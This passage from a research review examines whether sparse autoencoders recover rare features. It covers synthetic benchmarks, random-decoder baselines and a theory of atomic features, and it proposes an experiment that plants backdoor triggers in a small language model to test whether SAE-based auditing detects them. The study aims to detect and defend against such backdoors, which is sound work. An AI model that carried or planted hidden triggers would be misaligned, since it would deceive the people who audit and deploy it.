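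Researchers can measure omissions exactly if they generate the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so neither number was too small. In the more realistic of two versions of the data, occurrence rates ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, and roughly 58% of the features occurred in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

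Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in these data. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. (Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct well using only part of the dictionary.) Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

Uneven occurrence rates alone reduced TopK's recovery from almost all the features to less than half. Every design had the same data, so the difference between designs is strong evidence that the design of an SAE affects how many rare features it finds, at least in synthetic data. But the other three designs also recovered almost nothing when all the features were equally common, so their failure isn't specific to rare features. The experiment did not involve sharpness, because the features were not functions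 of any input text.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first had its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second had its encoder directions fixed instead. In the third, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

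These baselines did about as well as fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's knowledge. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

A planted-backdoor experiment should include the same kind of baseline. Among thousands of latents, the best one can separate triggered prompts from the rest by chance, as Anthropic's random directions sometimes did. If an SAE with a frozen random decoder detects the trigger equally well, the trained SAE's success doesn't show that it learned the feature. The comparison can't identify which features the trained SAE missed or why.

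### Changing the size and training data of a dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of which features a dictionary should recover first. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. Let pᵢ be the occurrence rate of atom i, and let T(m) be the combined occurrence rates of all atoms except the m most common. They prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers every atom for which

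pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The proof assumes that the dictionary's loss is close to the best possible, that it uses a suitable number of active latents, and that no two atoms always occur together.

The guarantee covers only the most common atoms. Suppose the occurrence rate of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², so T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. With C = 1, a dictionary of 16,384 latents is guaranteed to recover the 128 most common atoms, and one of 131,072 latents about 362. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but they still recovered the most common ones first. If the theory is right, a rare trigger will be among the last features a growing dictionary learns.

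Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

- Features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
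- Large dictionaries should recover both general features and the more specific ones within them. Average recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best at one of the two largest sizes. In one example, the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at larger sizes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds. Both can be true if common features persist while rare features, which become more numerous as dictionaries grow, differ from run to run. Peng and colleagues did find that common features were more likely to persist. The two studies also used different kinds of model.

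Each prediction suggests a test for a planted trigger. If the trigger's latent appears only in larger dictionaries, the smaller ones probably had too few latents for the objective to favour it. If the latent appears only when the training text contains triggers, the tool missed it elsewhere because of the data. If a general latent stops responding to triggered inputs, allowing more latents to be active may restore its response, as it did for the words beginning with "a". That would point to the sparsity setting as the cause.

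A dictionary could pass the three original tests and still lack a trigger. The matches mostly involve features common enough for several dictionaries to learn. A match also shows only that two dictionaries contain similar directions, not that the model uses them.

### A proposed experiment on rarity and sharpness

The tests above don't separate the effects of rarity and sharpness. The experiment outlined here, an original proposal rather than a published study, would vary the two independently by planting backdoors in a small language model.

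The researchers would vary sharpness by fine-tuning three versions of the model with the same 20 trigger phrases and the same number of examples. The fine-tuning data for the broad version would also include reworded trigger phrases followed by the hidden behaviour. The data for the sharp version would include near misses followed by normal behaviour, and the data for the intermediate version would include neither. The researchers would then measure how often near misses activate each backdoor, since fine-tuning may not produce the intended sharpness.

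The researchers would vary how often each phrase occurs in the SAE's training text. They would take 500 million tokens, remove any near misses and insert each exact phrase 0, 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 times, for a maximum rate of one occurrence per 10,000 tokens. Each rate would apply to four of the 20 phrases. The researchers would make five versions of the text and rotate the phrases through the rates, so that an unusually easy phrase could not distort the comparison.

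Every SAE would have the same number of latents. SAEs given the same version of the text would receive the same tokens in the same order. With three models, five texts, four designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE) and three seeds, the experiment would need 180 SAEs. Each combination of sharpness, rate and design would have 60 results, from 20 phrases and three seeds.

An SAE would count as recovering a backdoor if one latent had an F1 of at least 0.9 and switching that latent off at least halved the attack success rate. The second condition excludes latents that detect the trigger but play no part in the backdoor, like the one in *LLM Forensics*. The researchers would choose the latent on one set of prompts and score it on another that includes near misses. Recall is the share of the 60 cases in which the SAE recovers the backdoor. The recall of SAEs with frozen random decoders would serve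 as the chance baseline.

If sharpness itself causes omissions, recall should be lower for sharp backdoors than for broad ones at the same occurrence rate, even at the highest rate. If only rarity matters, then as backdoors become rarer, recall should fall by the same amount at every level of sharpness. The researchers would also need to measure how strongly the activations represent each backdoor, because sharp backdoors might be represented more weakly, which would reduce recall even if sharpness had no effect of its own.

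For each backdoor that an SAE misses, the researchers could train the SAE again with one latent already set to the direction that a linear probe finds for the trigger. The outcome would help to identify the cause:

| Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No linear probe separates the triggered prompts, but a nonlinear probe does | Architecture |
| The latent works at first, but training moves it to another feature or switches it off | Objective |
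| The latent survives, and the final loss is lower than in the original run | Optimisation |
| SAEs learn the latent without help once the text contains triggers | Training data |

All of these measurements show what an auditor could find with the triggers. To test what an auditor could find without them, the researchers would give a separate team the models, the dictionaries and ordinary text, and ask it to identify the trigger phrases. Some of the models should have no backdoor, so that the researchers can also count false alarms.
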